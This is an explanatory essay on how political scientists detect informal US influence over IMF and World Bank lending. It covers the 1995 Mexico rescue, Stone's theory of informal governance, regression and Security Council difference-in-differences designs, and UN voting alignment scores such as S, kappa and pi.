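# Measuring informal great-power influence inside international organizations

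## What informal influence is and why votes do not show it

International organizations have written rules about who votes, with what weight and on which questions. Informal influence is the effect a state has on an organization's decisions other than through its votes and formal rights. For example, a finance ministry might telephone the organization's head before a proposal goes out, or a government might let it be known that its own money depends on the decision. Political scientists have studied this mostly at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, where the United States is the dominant member. Such contacts rarely leave a public record, so researchers examine the decisions themselves to see whether countries friendly with the dominant member get more money, easier terms or quicker answers than the organization's own criteria would give them.

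### The organizations and how they divide the work

The IMF, or "the Fund", lends to countries that are running out of foreign currency. In return, the borrower promises policy changes, such as a smaller budget deficit, which is known as conditionality. Each member pays in a quota that roughly follows the size of its economy and determines nearly all of its votes. The World Bank lends for development, from roads and farms to reforms of public finance, and also weights votes by money. In March 2026, the United States held 16.05 per cent of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm, while Britain and France held less than 4 per cent each, according to *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith.

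Two United Nations bodies also matter here, mainly because researchers use their votes to learn about the borrowers. The General Assembly gives every member state one vote. Most of its resolutions are only recommendations, but the votes on them record governments' positions on dozens of questions a year. The Security Council has fifteen members and can impose sanctions or authorize force. Its five permanent members (the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom) hold a veto. The other ten serve two-year terms, during which a great power may want their votes.

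At both lenders, permanent staff prepare decisions and an executive board of member-state representatives approves them. IMF staff negotiate a programme with the borrower, and other departments check the draft. The managing director, who heads the staff and chairs the board, then formally proposes the loan, which nobody else can do. Each lender's board has 25 directors. The largest members each have their own director, and the other members form groups that each share one. Drawing on two decades as the Fund's Secretary, Van Houtven (2002) wrote in *Governance of the IMF* that the board accepts the managing director's judgement on a borrower's programme in all but the rarest cases.

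The United States holds about a sixth of the votes at the IMF. That is enough to block charter amendments and quota changes, which take 85 per cent of the votes. An ordinary loan takes only a simple majority, so the United States can neither approve nor block one alone.

### Mexico, 1995

The rescue of Mexico is one of the few cases in which documents show a government pressuring the head of the IMF. They also show how easily an observer can misidentify where the pressure occurred.

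Mexico devalued the peso in December 1994. At the start of that month, the country had $12.5 billion in reserves against $30 billion of dollar-linked notes falling due in 1995, according to *Mexico's Financial Crisis* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Clinton administration asked Congress for $40 billion in loan guarantees. On 30 January the Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, told the White House he was pulling the plan because it was certain to lose. Around midnight the president settled for $20 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a Treasury account he could use without a congressional vote.

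By seven the next morning, the IMF's managing director, Michel Camdessus, had decided to ask his board to raise the Fund's own loan from $7.8 billion to $17.8 billion. The largest previous commitment, to India in 1981, was $5.8 billion. The new figure was nearly five times the limit in the Fund's normal credit guidelines, according to the Bank of England's *The evolving role of the IMF*.

This looked like an American order to European governments, and American officials encouraged that impression. Clinton's announcement implied that he had arranged the money, and the Treasury Secretary, Robert Rubin, publicly credited his under secretary, Lawrence Summers. The IMF's *Tequila Hangover*, a chapter of the Fund's history by James Boughton, gives a different account, in which Camdessus thought of the increase himself and consulted nobody in the US administration before telling Rubin, who asked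 incredulously whether he could deliver it. The Fund has some interest in presenting its managing director as independent, but the chapter is based on internal files and interviews, and Rubin's memoir also describes the move as a surprise. Still, Summers had telephoned Camdessus's deputy six hours earlier to report that Washington was halving its share. German officials complained, with some justification, that this had in effect forced the IMF to make up the difference. A state can influence an organization without asking for anything, by changing what it does with its own money.

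The explicit pressure came three weeks later. Camdessus planned to seek the extra $10 billion first from central banks outside the main industrial countries, with the IMF covering any shortfall. Rubin thought that the IMF had committed the full sum for the medium term. On 21 February, hours before Mexico and the United States were to sign their loan agreement, Rubin called Camdessus and threatened to cancel it unless he promised the whole $17.8 billion. Rubin then made the dispute public in his statement at the signing. Camdessus took three options to the board, including calling Rubin's bluff by withdrawing the extra money. Two days later the board let the commitment stand but told Camdessus to keep looking for outside lenders.

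Very little of this is in the official record. The minutes for 22 February record that the managing director reported on the US agreement with Mexico and on Rubin's statement, and those for 24 February that directors met in restricted session to discuss "certain issues" related to the loan. The board's decision of 1 February is hardly more informative. When that meeting broke up, seven European directors with about 32 per cent of the votes appeared to oppose the loan, but only five were recorded as abstaining. The French representative had instructions to voice concern without formally objecting, and the Belgian representative withdrew his abstention on orders from his finance minister. The votes alone show a loan that passed comfortably despite some European discontent, with no trace of Rubin's threat.

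### Why boards seldom vote

In the Mexico case some directors abstained, which was unusual. The IMF's Rule C-10 requires the chairman to ascertain "the sense of the meeting" in place of a formal vote, and the World Bank's board works in much the same way. Directors speak in turn while the chair informally counts the voting weight on each side, and there is a consensus once one side has enough weight to win a formal vote. Voting shares therefore still matter, but directors don't have to cast votes, and researchers have no roll call to analyse.

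Most of the bargaining happens before the board votes. Randall Stone, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, had access to confidential files on six IMF crisis loans from 1995 to 2001. In *IMF Governance and Financial Crises with Systemic Importance*, he found that the leading shareholders settled the size of the financing informally, usually in a conference call among deputy finance ministers of the G7, the seven large industrial democracies. Management took a programme to the board only when it was sure of a comfortable majority. Even with these files, Stone found it very difficult in some cases to reconstruct how the final amount was decided.

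Other practices also keep disagreement out of the record. According to a PONARS Eurasia report of a talk by Stone, states that dislike a proposal the United States supports mostly abstain, out of what he calls a norm of deference. A director who represents a dozen countries can mention their disagreements but cannot split the vote, so the tally does not show dissent within the group. When Van Houtven wrote, the Fund kept board minutes closed for twenty years, and a growing number of informal meetings had no detailed minutes.

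Recorded votes can make a powerful member look weaker than it is. Malis and colleagues cite a State Department count of more than 500 development-bank and IMF loans that came to a vote between January 1977 and April 1978. The United States voted against 10 and abstained on 17, and all 27 were approved. If American officials had quietly stopped a proposal or had it rewritten in advance, it would not appear as an American defeat. Recorded opposition therefore covers only cases where informal influence failed or nobody tried to use it. The votes do show that Washington could not stop every loan it disliked.

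Van Houtven argues that deciding by consensus protects small members, because a director with few votes can persuade, delay and trade one part of a package against another. In 2000 developing countries defeated a G7 proposal on the interest the Fund charges and got their own version adopted. The absence of votes is therefore not evidence that powerful members dominate.

### Stone's theory of informal governance

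Stone (2011), in *Controlling Institutions*, asks how the United States can control the IMF with only 17 per cent of the votes. The answer starts from three kinds of power, which Stone (2013) defines in *Informal governance in international organizations*. Formal power is votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get a result by going outside normal channels, though this has drawbacks. Structural power is having an attractive alternative to the organization that would hurt the other members if the state took it.

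According to this argument, a state with a good alternative cannot credibly promise to obey rules that would badly damage its interests, because other members know it could leave. Weaker states can make that promise, since leaving would hurt them more. Both sides gain from a trade over time. In ordinary periods the formal rules apply, and weaker members hold a larger share of formal control than their resources would justify. When the leading state has strong interests at stake, it temporarily takes over the decision and the others give way.

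The trade depends on two limits. Meddling must have some drawback for the leading state, usually bad publicity, or it would become routine, but if the drawback were too great, that state might disengage and withdraw its resources. The other members must also expect to do better inside the organization than outside it, even with the manipulation. Stone does not think these limits always hold. He judges that the IMF has tilted so far towards American preferences that it has lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world.

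An institution's design affects how easily great powers can influence it informally. They can do so easily when the executive has wide discretion and the board is weak, as at the IMF. Court-like procedures, such as Stone's example of dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization, make it harder because judges have to justify their rulings by legal reasoning.

Rubin's threat fits the theory, but it is not a typical case. Stone writes that the key to structural power is to avoid having to use it openly. A state that gets its way quietly does not need to threaten anyone, so archives probably over-represent quarrels.

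The theory implies that informal influence is hard to measure. Stone, in *Controlling Institutions*, expects American influence to be observable when the United States pushes for exceptions to the rules, which he expects it to do only for important countries that urgently need the money. He tests this on the Fund's records of loan conditions and their enforcement. Most decisions should therefore show no sign of American influence. Suppose a lender makes 200 loans of equal size, and the dominant member cares about ten of them and gets each of the ten raised by half. The average loan grows by 2.5 per cent, which ordinary variation between borrowers would easily hide. A researcher has to identify the ten loans before looking at the results, because otherwise any null result could be attributed to low stakes and the theory would be impossible to refute.

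Exceptions are easiest to defend on the merits in the important cases. Camdessus and most of his senior staff believed that a Mexican default could spread to other countries, but European directors doubted it. Whether the loan was a favour to Washington depends partly on who was right. In most of the six crises, Stone found that American preferences did not differ much from those of the other G7 governments or from the strategy the Fund preferred.

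### Influence through the rules

Other scholars think the formal rules explain more than Stone allows. Malis and colleagues attribute to Mark Copelovitch the view that the IMF answers to its five largest shareholders as a group, and that its staff have more freedom to act when the five disagree. They also cite newer work on directors' comments in board discussions, which concludes that formal and informal governance complement each other.

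Their own model shows how vote shares could tilt decisions with no pressure from anyone. The dominant member holds a share α of the votes, and a project needs a simple majority to pass. A project the dominant member supports needs a fraction (½ − α)/(1 − α) of the remaining votes, while one it opposes needs ½/(1 − α). With α at 16 per cent, these fractions are about 40 and 60 per cent. Staff who want their proposals approved will therefore put forward weaker projects when the dominant member likes them. The assumptions are highly simplified (the staff care only about approvals, and in the main version the dominant member cares only about politics), but the mechanism does not seem far-fetched.

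The accounts also imply different patterns in the data. If staff anticipate votes, every proposal should lean slightly and consistently towards the dominant member. If shareholders act as a coalition, favours should go to borrowers on whom the large members agree. Under Stone's theory, exceptions should be rare but large. Favourable treatment may also arise without any state's involvement. Jeffrey Chwieroth, whose work Stone summarizes, found that countries whose economic policymakers trained in the same tradition as IMF staff receive larger loans. A simple finding that America's friends do well is compatible with more than one of these accounts.

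Researchers look for informal influence using four kinds of indicator. Allocation indicators compare the recipients, amounts and terms of loans or aid with those the organization's stated criteria would predict. Alignment indicators measure how close each country is politically to the dominant member, often using General Assembly votes, so that researchers can check whether closer countries fare better. Staffing indicators compare a country's share of secretariat posts with a benchmark share. Timing indicators record how quickly the organization approves, pays out or suspends loans or aid, and which countries it keeps waiting.

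## Designing a test that separates influence from shared interests

Suppose an American ally receives a large IMF loan. The United States may have pressed for it, or the ally may have been in such trouble that it would have got the same loan anyway. Nobody can observe what the IMF would have lent without American interest, so researchers estimate it from how the IMF treats other countries, or the same country at other times. They pick an outcome, work out what it would be under the organization's criteria, and measure how important each country is to the dominant member. They then check whether decisions depart from the criteria for the countries most important to that member.

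### Outcome, benchmark and interest

The outcome should be something the organization decides at a point where pressure would be useful. For the IMF, *Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2018) uses the amount the Fund commits, because this is settled before a programme starts, while later payments depend mainly on whether the borrower keeps its promises. For direct US aid, it uses payments, because these often arrive late and a favoured government may wait less. The choice of outcome can change the result. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) found that elected members of the Security Council got more World Bank projects but not larger loans. Testing many outcomes and reporting only the one that shows an effect also risks a false positive. With ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance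 of at least one is about 40 per cent.

A benchmark is easiest to find when the organization uses a formula. The IMF and the World Bank rate the risk that a poor country will be unable to pay its debts. Lang (2018), in *Political Decisions, Economic Effects*, compares the rating that follows mechanically from their framework with the one the country received. A gap shows where somebody used discretion.

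Most lending has no such formula, so researchers estimate how much the lender usually provides to a country based on factors that ought to matter, such as reserves, debt, income and population. This benchmark reflects the lender's usual behaviour, so it will not reveal a bias that affects every borrower equally. It can also hide the favouritism the researcher is looking for. If staff make a friendly government's debt forecast more optimistic to justify a bigger loan, and the researcher controls for that forecast, the loan will look ordinary. Data that the lender's staff did not produce are safer, where they exist.

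Common measures of the dominant member's interest include General Assembly votes, American aid and a seat on the Security Council. In *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?*, Copelovitch and Powers (2021) distinguish between being close to the United States and being important to it. Their results depend heavily on the measure. Countries closer to the United States in General Assembly voting were somewhat more likely to start an IMF programme, while countries closer to it in treaty commitments were less likely to. Any measure should predate the decision. Dreher and colleagues use a country's General Assembly votes from two to five years earlier, so that joining the Security Council cannot affect the score.

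### The basic regression

Most studies then estimate some version of this equation:

Yᵢₜ = β·Interestᵢₜ + γ·Needᵢₜ + μᵢ + τₜ + εᵢₜ

Here i is the country, t is the year, and Y is the outcome, such as the size of a loan. Interest measures how much the dominant member cares about the country. Need stands for the benchmark variables, usually several, each with its own γ. The coefficient β is the change in the outcome when interest rises by one unit and everything else in the equation stays the same. If the equation includes everything else that matters, β is the estimate of favouritism.

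The country fixed effect, μᵢ, is a separate constant for each country that absorbs whatever stays the same about it during the period, such as its location or colonial history. β therefore comes from comparing each country with itself, in years when the dominant member cared more and years when it cared less. The year fixed effect, τₜ, absorbs whatever affects all countries at once, such as a global recession or a general rise in prices. The error term, εᵢₜ, is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

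A regression with country fixed effects can detect whether a lender treats a country differently when the great power's interest in it changes, but it cannot measure a permanent advantage. If a lender has favoured one loyal ally to the same degree for thirty years, the ally's fixed effect absorbs all of that favouritism.

Loans vary widely in size, so researchers usually take the natural logarithm of the amount. A coefficient then describes a proportional change, which the formula 100 × (e^β − 1) converts into a percentage. A coefficient of 0.40 means about 49 per cent more, because e^0.40 is about 1.49, while −0.40 means about 33 per cent less. If the outcome is whether a country got a loan, the coefficient in this kind of model is a change in probability, so 0.03 means an increase of three percentage points.

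The uncertainty also needs converting into percentages. When Copelovitch and Powers measured distance from the United States by treaty commitments, an increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) was associated with loans about 62 per cent larger (a coefficient of 0.481, with a standard error of 0.184). The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 13 to 132 per cent, so the direction of the relationship is fairly clear but its size is not.

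Dreher and colleagues add one to every loan amount before taking the logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and only about a third of the country-years in their data fall under an IMF programme. This keeps non-borrowers in the sample but makes the coefficient harder to interpret. With loans in millions, going from zero to 100 raises the logged outcome by 4.62, while going from 100 to 150 raises it by only 0.40. A few extra borrowers can therefore produce a large coefficient even if no existing loan grew. The units also matter, because with loans in thousands, going from zero to the same loan would raise the logged outcome by 11.5.

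### Other explanations for a positive result

The simplest alternative explanation is that the favoured country needed more money for reasons the benchmark missed. A government can hide losses or run out of reserves between annual figures. If the United States pays more attention to countries in trouble, its interest rises with this unmeasured need, and β reflects both. In 1995, for example, Washington cared so much about Mexico partly because the crisis there was severe. Adding control variables helps only if they measure the need that the benchmark missed.

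The other large shareholders may also want what the United States wants. Copelovitch and Powers report that, between 1983 and 2003, the alignment scores of the IMF's five largest shareholders with borrowers were highly correlated, at 0.75 to 0.94. A borrower close to the United States was usually close to Germany and Japan too, so generous treatment could reflect the wishes of any of them. Distance from the average of all five explained the start of IMF programmes slightly better than distance from the United States did.

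A researcher can put American and German alignment into the same regression, but only the cases where the two differ help separate their effects. If their correlation is r, the standard error on each coefficient grows by a factor of about 1/√(1 − r²), which is 1.5 at a correlation of 0.75 and 2.9 at 0.94. Offsetting this would take between two and nine times as many observations. Open disagreements are therefore valuable. In 1989 the United States strongly supported an immediate increase in Mexico's IMF loan, but Britain and Germany opposed it and the Fund postponed the increase. Although this is only one case, it is better evidence of who controls the Fund than a dozen loans that everybody wanted.

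Some evidence does point to the United States in particular. Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, estimates that the IMF was 39 per cent more likely to approve programmes for recipients of American aid, while aid from other rich countries had no detectable effect. In the same analysis, however, voting with the United States at the UN had no detectable effect either.

Selection is harder to deal with, because loan terms exist only for countries that borrow, and a government has to ask first. Copelovitch and Powers examined 5,738 country-years for new IMF programmes but had a loan size for only 741. Suppose America's friends ask for help early because they expect a sympathetic hearing, while other governments wait until they are desperate. The friends who borrow will be in better shape and need fewer conditions, even if IMF staff treat everybody alike. The bias could also run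 the other way. Malis and colleagues cite Lipscy and Lee, who found that allies of powerful states hold smaller reserves and have more financial crises. If those allies are in worse shape when they come to the Fund, terms that look ordinary may be generous.

Stone handles selection by modelling both the government's decision to apply and the IMF's decision to approve. A programme appears in the data only if both agree, and when there is no programme, the data do not show who refused. To tell the decisions apart, he needs variables that affect one but not the other. He assumes that a recent election affects only the government's willingness to apply and that American aid affects only the IMF's answer. The results depend heavily on the assumption about aid. If American officials encourage friendly governments to apply, the model will wrongly count the extra programmes as favourable treatment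 by the Fund.

### How influence can escape a test

A null result can mislead when staff anticipate what the dominant member wants. In the model by Malis and colleagues, staff set a lower threshold for projects the dominant member likes, and the projects they hold back never reach the board. Suppose staff consider 50 projects from friendly countries and 50 equally good ones from elsewhere, then put forward 40 from the friendly countries and 20 from the others. The board approves all 60. A researcher with only the board's records will find a 100 per cent approval rate for both groups, although projects from friendly countries were twice as likely to get money.

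The best remedy is to start counting earlier, with all projects under consideration or, if that list is unavailable, all eligible countries. Another is to compare project outcomes. The same model implies that, among funded projects, those the dominant member supports will on average do less for development than those it opposes, because they had to meet a lower threshold. Researchers can check this using the World Bank's evaluations of completed projects, although projects in friendly countries may also do worse because those countries are harder places to work. Anticipation is a realistic concern, since Malis and colleagues cite research by Clark and Dolan finding that staff absorb the preferences of powerful members.

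Averages can also hide influence if, as Stone argues, it occurs only in exceptional cases. He therefore lets the effect of interest vary with the borrower's vulnerability. A simple version of the regression replaces β·Interest with β₁·Interest + β₂·(Interest × Vulnerability). The effect of interest is then β₁ + β₂ × Vulnerability, which could be close to zero in ordinary times and large in a crisis.

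Dreher and colleagues use a similar term to test the dirty-work hypothesis, the claim that governments use international organizations for favours they do not want to be seen giving. The United States can openly send aid to a friend that votes with it on the Security Council. If the member is not a usual friend, an IMF loan attracts less attention at home than direct aid would. On this theory, a regression that only tests whether America's friends get larger IMF loans looks for the effect in the wrong countries, and it could show no effect even if the United States regularly used the Fund to reward votes.

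### Comparing changes when a country joins the Security Council

Many of these problems shrink if the dominant member's interest in a country changes for reasons unrelated to the country's need. Elected seats on the Security Council come close to providing such a change. When a country joins, the United States suddenly has a reason to want its vote, and that reason largely disappears when the country's two-year term ends.

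In an invented example, several developing countries join the Council, and their average loan rises from 100 million dollars to 150 million. Over the same period, the average loan to similar countries outside the Council rises from 100 million to 110 million. The members' increase of 50 million overstates the effect of the seat, because loans also rose for countries without one. Subtracting the other countries' increase gives an estimated effect of (150 − 100) − (110 − 100) = 40 million dollars.

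Researchers call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the seat, the members' loans would also have risen by 10 million, to 110 million. The members therefore got 40 million, or 36 per cent, more than expected. With two groups and two periods, the basic regression also gives 40 million, because the country fixed effects remove differences in starting level and the year fixed effects remove the common increase of 10 million.

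Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that American aid closely follows Council membership, rising when a country joins and falling when it leaves. According to Mother Jones' *Foreign Aid Used to Manipulate U.N. Votes*, they used the fall to reject the idea that members get more aid because the seat makes them better known. A country would presumably not become obscure again as soon as its term ended.

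The method works only if countries do not win seats for reasons that also affect their loans. *The determinants of election to the United Nations Security Council* (2014) reports a norm of giving each country its turn and finds that development aid does not predict election. But richer developing countries win more often, and countries at war win less often. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more aid are more likely to win. Dreher and colleagues therefore control for income, population and war, and argue that the remaining variation in who holds a seat is unrelated to other causes of lending.

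In a dataset of 36,460 individual votes on 2,524 proposals, elected members sided with the United States every time in 321 of 620 country-years. Comparing those members with the rest can show who gets more money, but not whether they get it because of their votes, since governments that always agree with the United States may differ in other ways. The data also do not show whether the money came before the vote, as a bribe, or afterwards, as a reward.

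### What could still be wrong with the estimate of 40

Loans to the two groups may already have been following different trends. If the members' loans were on course to reach 130 before anyone won a seat, the effect is 20. Researchers should compare the groups' loans over several earlier years to see whether the trends had been similar.

Membership may also change what a country needs. *Selling Out on the UN Security Council* reports that members' economies contract by 3.5 per cent relative to countries not elected, which could justify more lending. *UN Security Council membership* (2023) links a seat to reduced conflict, which could change a country's finances and the projects it can run. If the lender's own criteria would justify an extra 15 for a weaker economy, at most 25 of the 40 could be a favour. Controlling for growth after the election doesn't fully solve this problem, because the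 loans themselves may affect growth.

The comparison countries may not be a fair baseline either. Suppose the lender has a fixed budget and the two groups are the same size. Without favouritism, each group might have averaged 130. In that case members gained 20 and the others lost 20, but the calculation still gives 40, twice the members' gain. In a small group, one unusual loan can also distort the average. With five new members, four unchanged loans of 100 and one of 350 average 150, and the large loan may have had nothing to do with the Council.

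This design is awkward to apply to the IMF. Copelovitch and Powers note that a loan can take six months or more to complete and that governments must request it. A new member with healthy finances has little reason to want one. Researchers have more opportunities to see an effect at a lender that finances projects in most years, such as the World Bank.

Comparing periods when the dominant member's motive is stronger with periods when it is weaker can address some of these objections. Kuziemko and Werker found that the extra aid to Security Council members was larger in years with key diplomatic events, when their votes should be worth more. An economic slump, or the extra publicity that comes with any seat, should also raise lending in quiet years, so comparing busy years with quiet ones removes much of its effect. The comparison is imperfect because busy years for the Council are often years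 of war, when members near the fighting may need more help.

Another comparison can be made between periods of divided and unified government in the United States. Under divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers of Congress, the president may struggle to get aid approved and have more reason to turn to an international lender. Clinton faced this problem over Mexico in 1995. A borrower's need for a loan is unlikely to depend on American elections.

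Researchers can also run placebo tests, which repeat the calculation where American influence should have no effect. Dreher and colleagues do this with organizations in which the United States has less power. If loans from those organizations also rose by 40 when countries joined the Council, greater need would be a more likely explanation than American pressure. Researchers can also repeat the calculation as if countries had joined several years earlier than they did. A large "effect" at the false date would suggest that the groups were already diverging. Finding no effect in a placebo test is reassuring only if the test includes enough loans to detect an effect of 40.

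Even a convincing estimate measures the effect of holding a Security Council seat, which may not be the effect of American pressure. France and Britain also care about Security Council votes and have their own directors at the IMF and the World Bank. Dreher and colleagues found similar patterns when they examined votes with those two countries. A new member might also use its position to ask for more money without prompting. To attribute this effect to the United States, a researcher would need cases in which Washington wanted a different vote from the other large shareholders, and such cases are uncommon.

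## Scoring how closely states align with a great power

An alignment score measures how closely two states' votes or positions match. Researchers studying whether the IMF favours America's friends usually take their scores from General Assembly votes, which go back to 1946. Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022), in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly*, cite a count of more than 50 published studies that used these votes between 1998 and 2013, and they believe the number has more than doubled since. But the same votes can produce quite different scores, and sometimes the choice of score determines whether a study finds any favouritism.

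### Counting agreements

Suppose the Assembly votes ten times in a year. The United States votes no on eight resolutions and yes on two. A country that borrows from the IMF votes no on five and yes on five, and it votes the same way as the United States on seven.

| | Borrower votes no | Borrower votes yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States votes no | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| United States votes yes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
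| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Raw agreement is the share of votes on which they match, 7/10 or 0.70. The remaining share, 0.30, is the observed disagreement, Dₒ. Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter proposed the S-score in 1999, and it became the usual measure in international relations. With yes and no votes only, it is

S = 1 − 2Dₒ

which runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Here S is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. It contains the same information as raw agreement on a different scale.

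Abstentions complicate the count. Most researchers treat an abstention as halfway between yes and no, using the formula

Dₒ = Σ wᵢⱼpᵢⱼ / 2

where pᵢⱼ is the share of resolutions on which the United States cast vote i and the borrower cast vote j. The weight wᵢⱼ is 0 if the votes match, 1 if one of the two abstained, and 2 if one voted yes and the other no. If the borrower had abstained on one of its three disagreements with Washington, Dₒ would be 0.25 and S would be 0.50. The halfway weight is a convention, and an abstention may really be a polite no.

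### Allowing for chance

Two states can agree often without having much in common. If each votes yes on nine resolutions out of ten for unrelated reasons, they will agree about 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Chance-corrected scores compare the observed disagreement with Dₑ, the disagreement that would be expected if the two states voted independently:

Score = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative score means agreement worse than chance. The two common versions, Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi, differ only in how they calculate Dₑ.

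Kappa keeps each state's own mix of yes and no votes. The United States votes no 80 per cent of the time and the borrower 50 per cent, so

Dₑ = (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.50

and kappa is 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.40. Pi gives both states the average mix, which is 65 per cent no and 35 per cent yes. Then

Dₑ = 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.455

and pi is 1 − 0.30/0.455, or about 0.34.

Häge (2011) showed in *Choice or Circumstance?* that the S-score can be written the same way, with Dₑ fixed at 0.5. S matches kappa in this example only because the borrower split its votes evenly. Elsewhere the fixed value can give odd results, especially when researchers calculate S from military alliances. Suppose two states each have alliances with 20 per cent of the world's countries but share no ally. They still "agree" about the 60 per cent of countries with which neither is allied, so S is 0.20, indicating mild alignment,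 while kappa and pi are both −0.25. Throughout the Cold War, S-scores based on alliances put Britain about as close to the Soviet Union as to the United States, and considerably closer to China than to the United States. Kappa and pi put Britain much further from both communist powers.

The choice between kappa and pi is less obvious for votes. Pi penalizes the borrower for casting fewer no votes than the United States, while kappa takes that difference as given. Häge originally preferred pi for the General Assembly because voting no takes no more effort than voting yes, so different mixes of votes should reflect different positions. Five years later, Häge and Hug (2016) chose kappa in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, because a state's mix depends heavily on the agenda. For example, a year with many resolutions on the Middle East will contain more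 American no votes even if no government has changed its mind. Both arguments are reasonable, so a result that appears with only one of the two scores is fragile.

### When the agenda changes

Now suppose a conflict breaks out and the Assembly holds two additional votes, both about the conflict. The United States votes no on both and the borrower votes yes. Raw agreement falls from 0.70 to 7/12, or 0.58, although neither government's preferences have changed. The chance-corrected scores also fall, kappa from 0.40 to 0.25 and pi from 0.34 to 0.11, and S falls from 0.40 to 0.17. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the borrower had moved away from the United States. This is a serious problem for studies of realignment, such as Strom Thacker's, which found that countries moving towards the United States were more likely to get IMF loans.

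In *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017) estimate a position, or ideal point, for each state instead of scoring pairs of states directly. Each state has an ideal point for each year from 1946 to 2012, on a single scale of attitudes towards the US-led liberal order. The alignment score is the distance between two states' ideal points, with a smaller distance meaning closer alignment.

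A simplified version shows why this helps. The United States is at 3 on the scale, the borrower is at 1, and each resolution has a cut point. States above the cut point vote no and states below it vote yes. In the original ten votes, five resolutions had cut points below 1, so both states voted no. Two had cut points above 3, so both voted yes. The other three had cut points between 1 and 3, so the states voted differently. The two new resolutions also have cut points between 1 and 3, so they add two disagreements, but the states are still 2 apart.

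Governments are less predictable than this, so models of this type add some randomness. A standard form is

Zᵢᵥ = βᵥθᵢₜ + εᵢᵥ

where θᵢₜ is the ideal point of state i in year t, βᵥ is how sharply resolution v divides states along the scale, and εᵢᵥ is random variation. The state votes yes if Z is below a lower threshold for that resolution, no if Z is above an upper threshold, and abstains in between. With β at 1, thresholds of 1.5 and 2.5 and random variation with a standard deviation of 1, the borrower at position 1 would vote yes 69 per cent of the time, abstain 24 per cent and vote no 7 per cent. For the United States at position 3, the yes and no figures are reversed. A computer searches for the positions and thresholds that best fit all the votes together.

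The votes of other countries help to locate each resolution within a year, but comparing different years is harder. If many more states oppose the United States this year than last, they may have changed their views, or the resolutions may have become more hostile to American policy. To separate the two, the model uses resolutions that come back in nearly the same form in several sessions and treats them as having the same thresholds and β each time. If states vote on a repeated resolution as they did before, the model estimates that their positions have not changed and attributes the new disagreements to the new resolutions. If many states switch sides on the repeated resolution, it estimates that their positions have changed.

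Häge and Hug think these assumptions are too strong. They note that the same text can take on a new meaning, and they point to research on the US Congress in which similar assumptions almost never held. They also doubt that one scale can describe world politics. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, found a stable second dimension, dividing rich countries from poor ones, only from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s. A single scale therefore seems adequate for recent decades. It is harder to justify in studies of IMF lending that start in the 1970s, since their early years fall in the period when the division between rich and poor mattered most.

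### Decisions without a vote

All these methods normally use recorded votes, but the Assembly adopts most of its resolutions by consensus. Häge and Hug found that the yearly share of resolutions adopted by recorded vote ranged from about 10 per cent to almost 50 per cent between 1945 and 2011. If the Assembly in the ten-vote example also adopted 20 resolutions by consensus, and a researcher counted each as a yes from both countries, raw agreement would rise from 0.70 to 0.90. S would rise to 0.80, and kappa and pi to about 0.71.

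Leaving out consensus decisions makes states look less friendly toward each other than they are. This would not affect comparisons over time if the share of consensus decisions were constant, but it changes. Häge and Hug illustrate the effect with invented votes in which the United States and the Soviet Union disagree on four of ten resolutions in each of two successive years. Other countries join them in consensus on two resolutions in the first year and four in the second. Leaving out consensus decisions raises measured disagreement from 0.50 to 0.67, although only the other countries' votes changed. With every decision included, disagreement is 0.40 in both years.

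The objection to counting consensus as agreement is that some governments accept a text they dislike because they were pressured or got something in return. Häge and Hug reply that the same is true of recorded yes votes. That is fair, but breaking a consensus probably takes more courage than joining thirty other states in voting no. The problem would be worse in a body that rarely votes, and the board of an AGI consortium could well be such a body.

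The choice can change a study's conclusion. In 2000 Alberto Alesina and David Dollar reported that countries that voted with the United States received more American aid. Häge and Hug repeated the analysis and also found a positive relationship when they used the original study's raw agreement figures. They then substituted other scores, using 358 observations of recipient countries over five-year periods:

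| Score | Recorded votes only | Consensus decisions included |
|---|---|---|
| S | −3.10 (2.00) | 1.92 (1.02) |
| Kappa | 0.82 (1.05) | 3.66 (1.41) |

The figures are the coefficients on alignment, with standard errors in brackets. Only kappa with consensus decisions is significant at the 5 per cent level. S with consensus decisions comes close, and the ranges around the two estimates overlap, so the contrast is a little weaker than it looks. Still, a researcher using S and recorded votes would have found no sign that Washington rewarded its friends. Researchers can easily try several scores, because the *Chance-Corrected Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity (FPSIM Version 2) Data* supply ready-made S, kappa and pi scores for 1946 to 2015.

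### All votes or important votes

Many Assembly votes are on subjects that the United States cares little about. Heraty and Kilby report in *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN* that, since 1983, American law has required the State Department to identify each year's most important votes and aid officials to consider how countries voted on them. Some researchers calculate alignment from these votes alone, because alignment on them is closer to what the United States might pay for.

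Scores based only on the votes the State Department considered important are imprecise because there are few such votes. In the 1980s the department picked ten recorded votes per session. If a country has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing with the United States on any vote, its score from ten votes has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 5 points from 80 votes. Much of the year-to-year change in a ten-vote score would therefore be noise. The recorded votes also leave out part of what Washington considered important. From 1988 the State Department also listed consensus decisions, including one on the war in Afghanistan, and for long periods it listed more consensus decisions than recorded votes.

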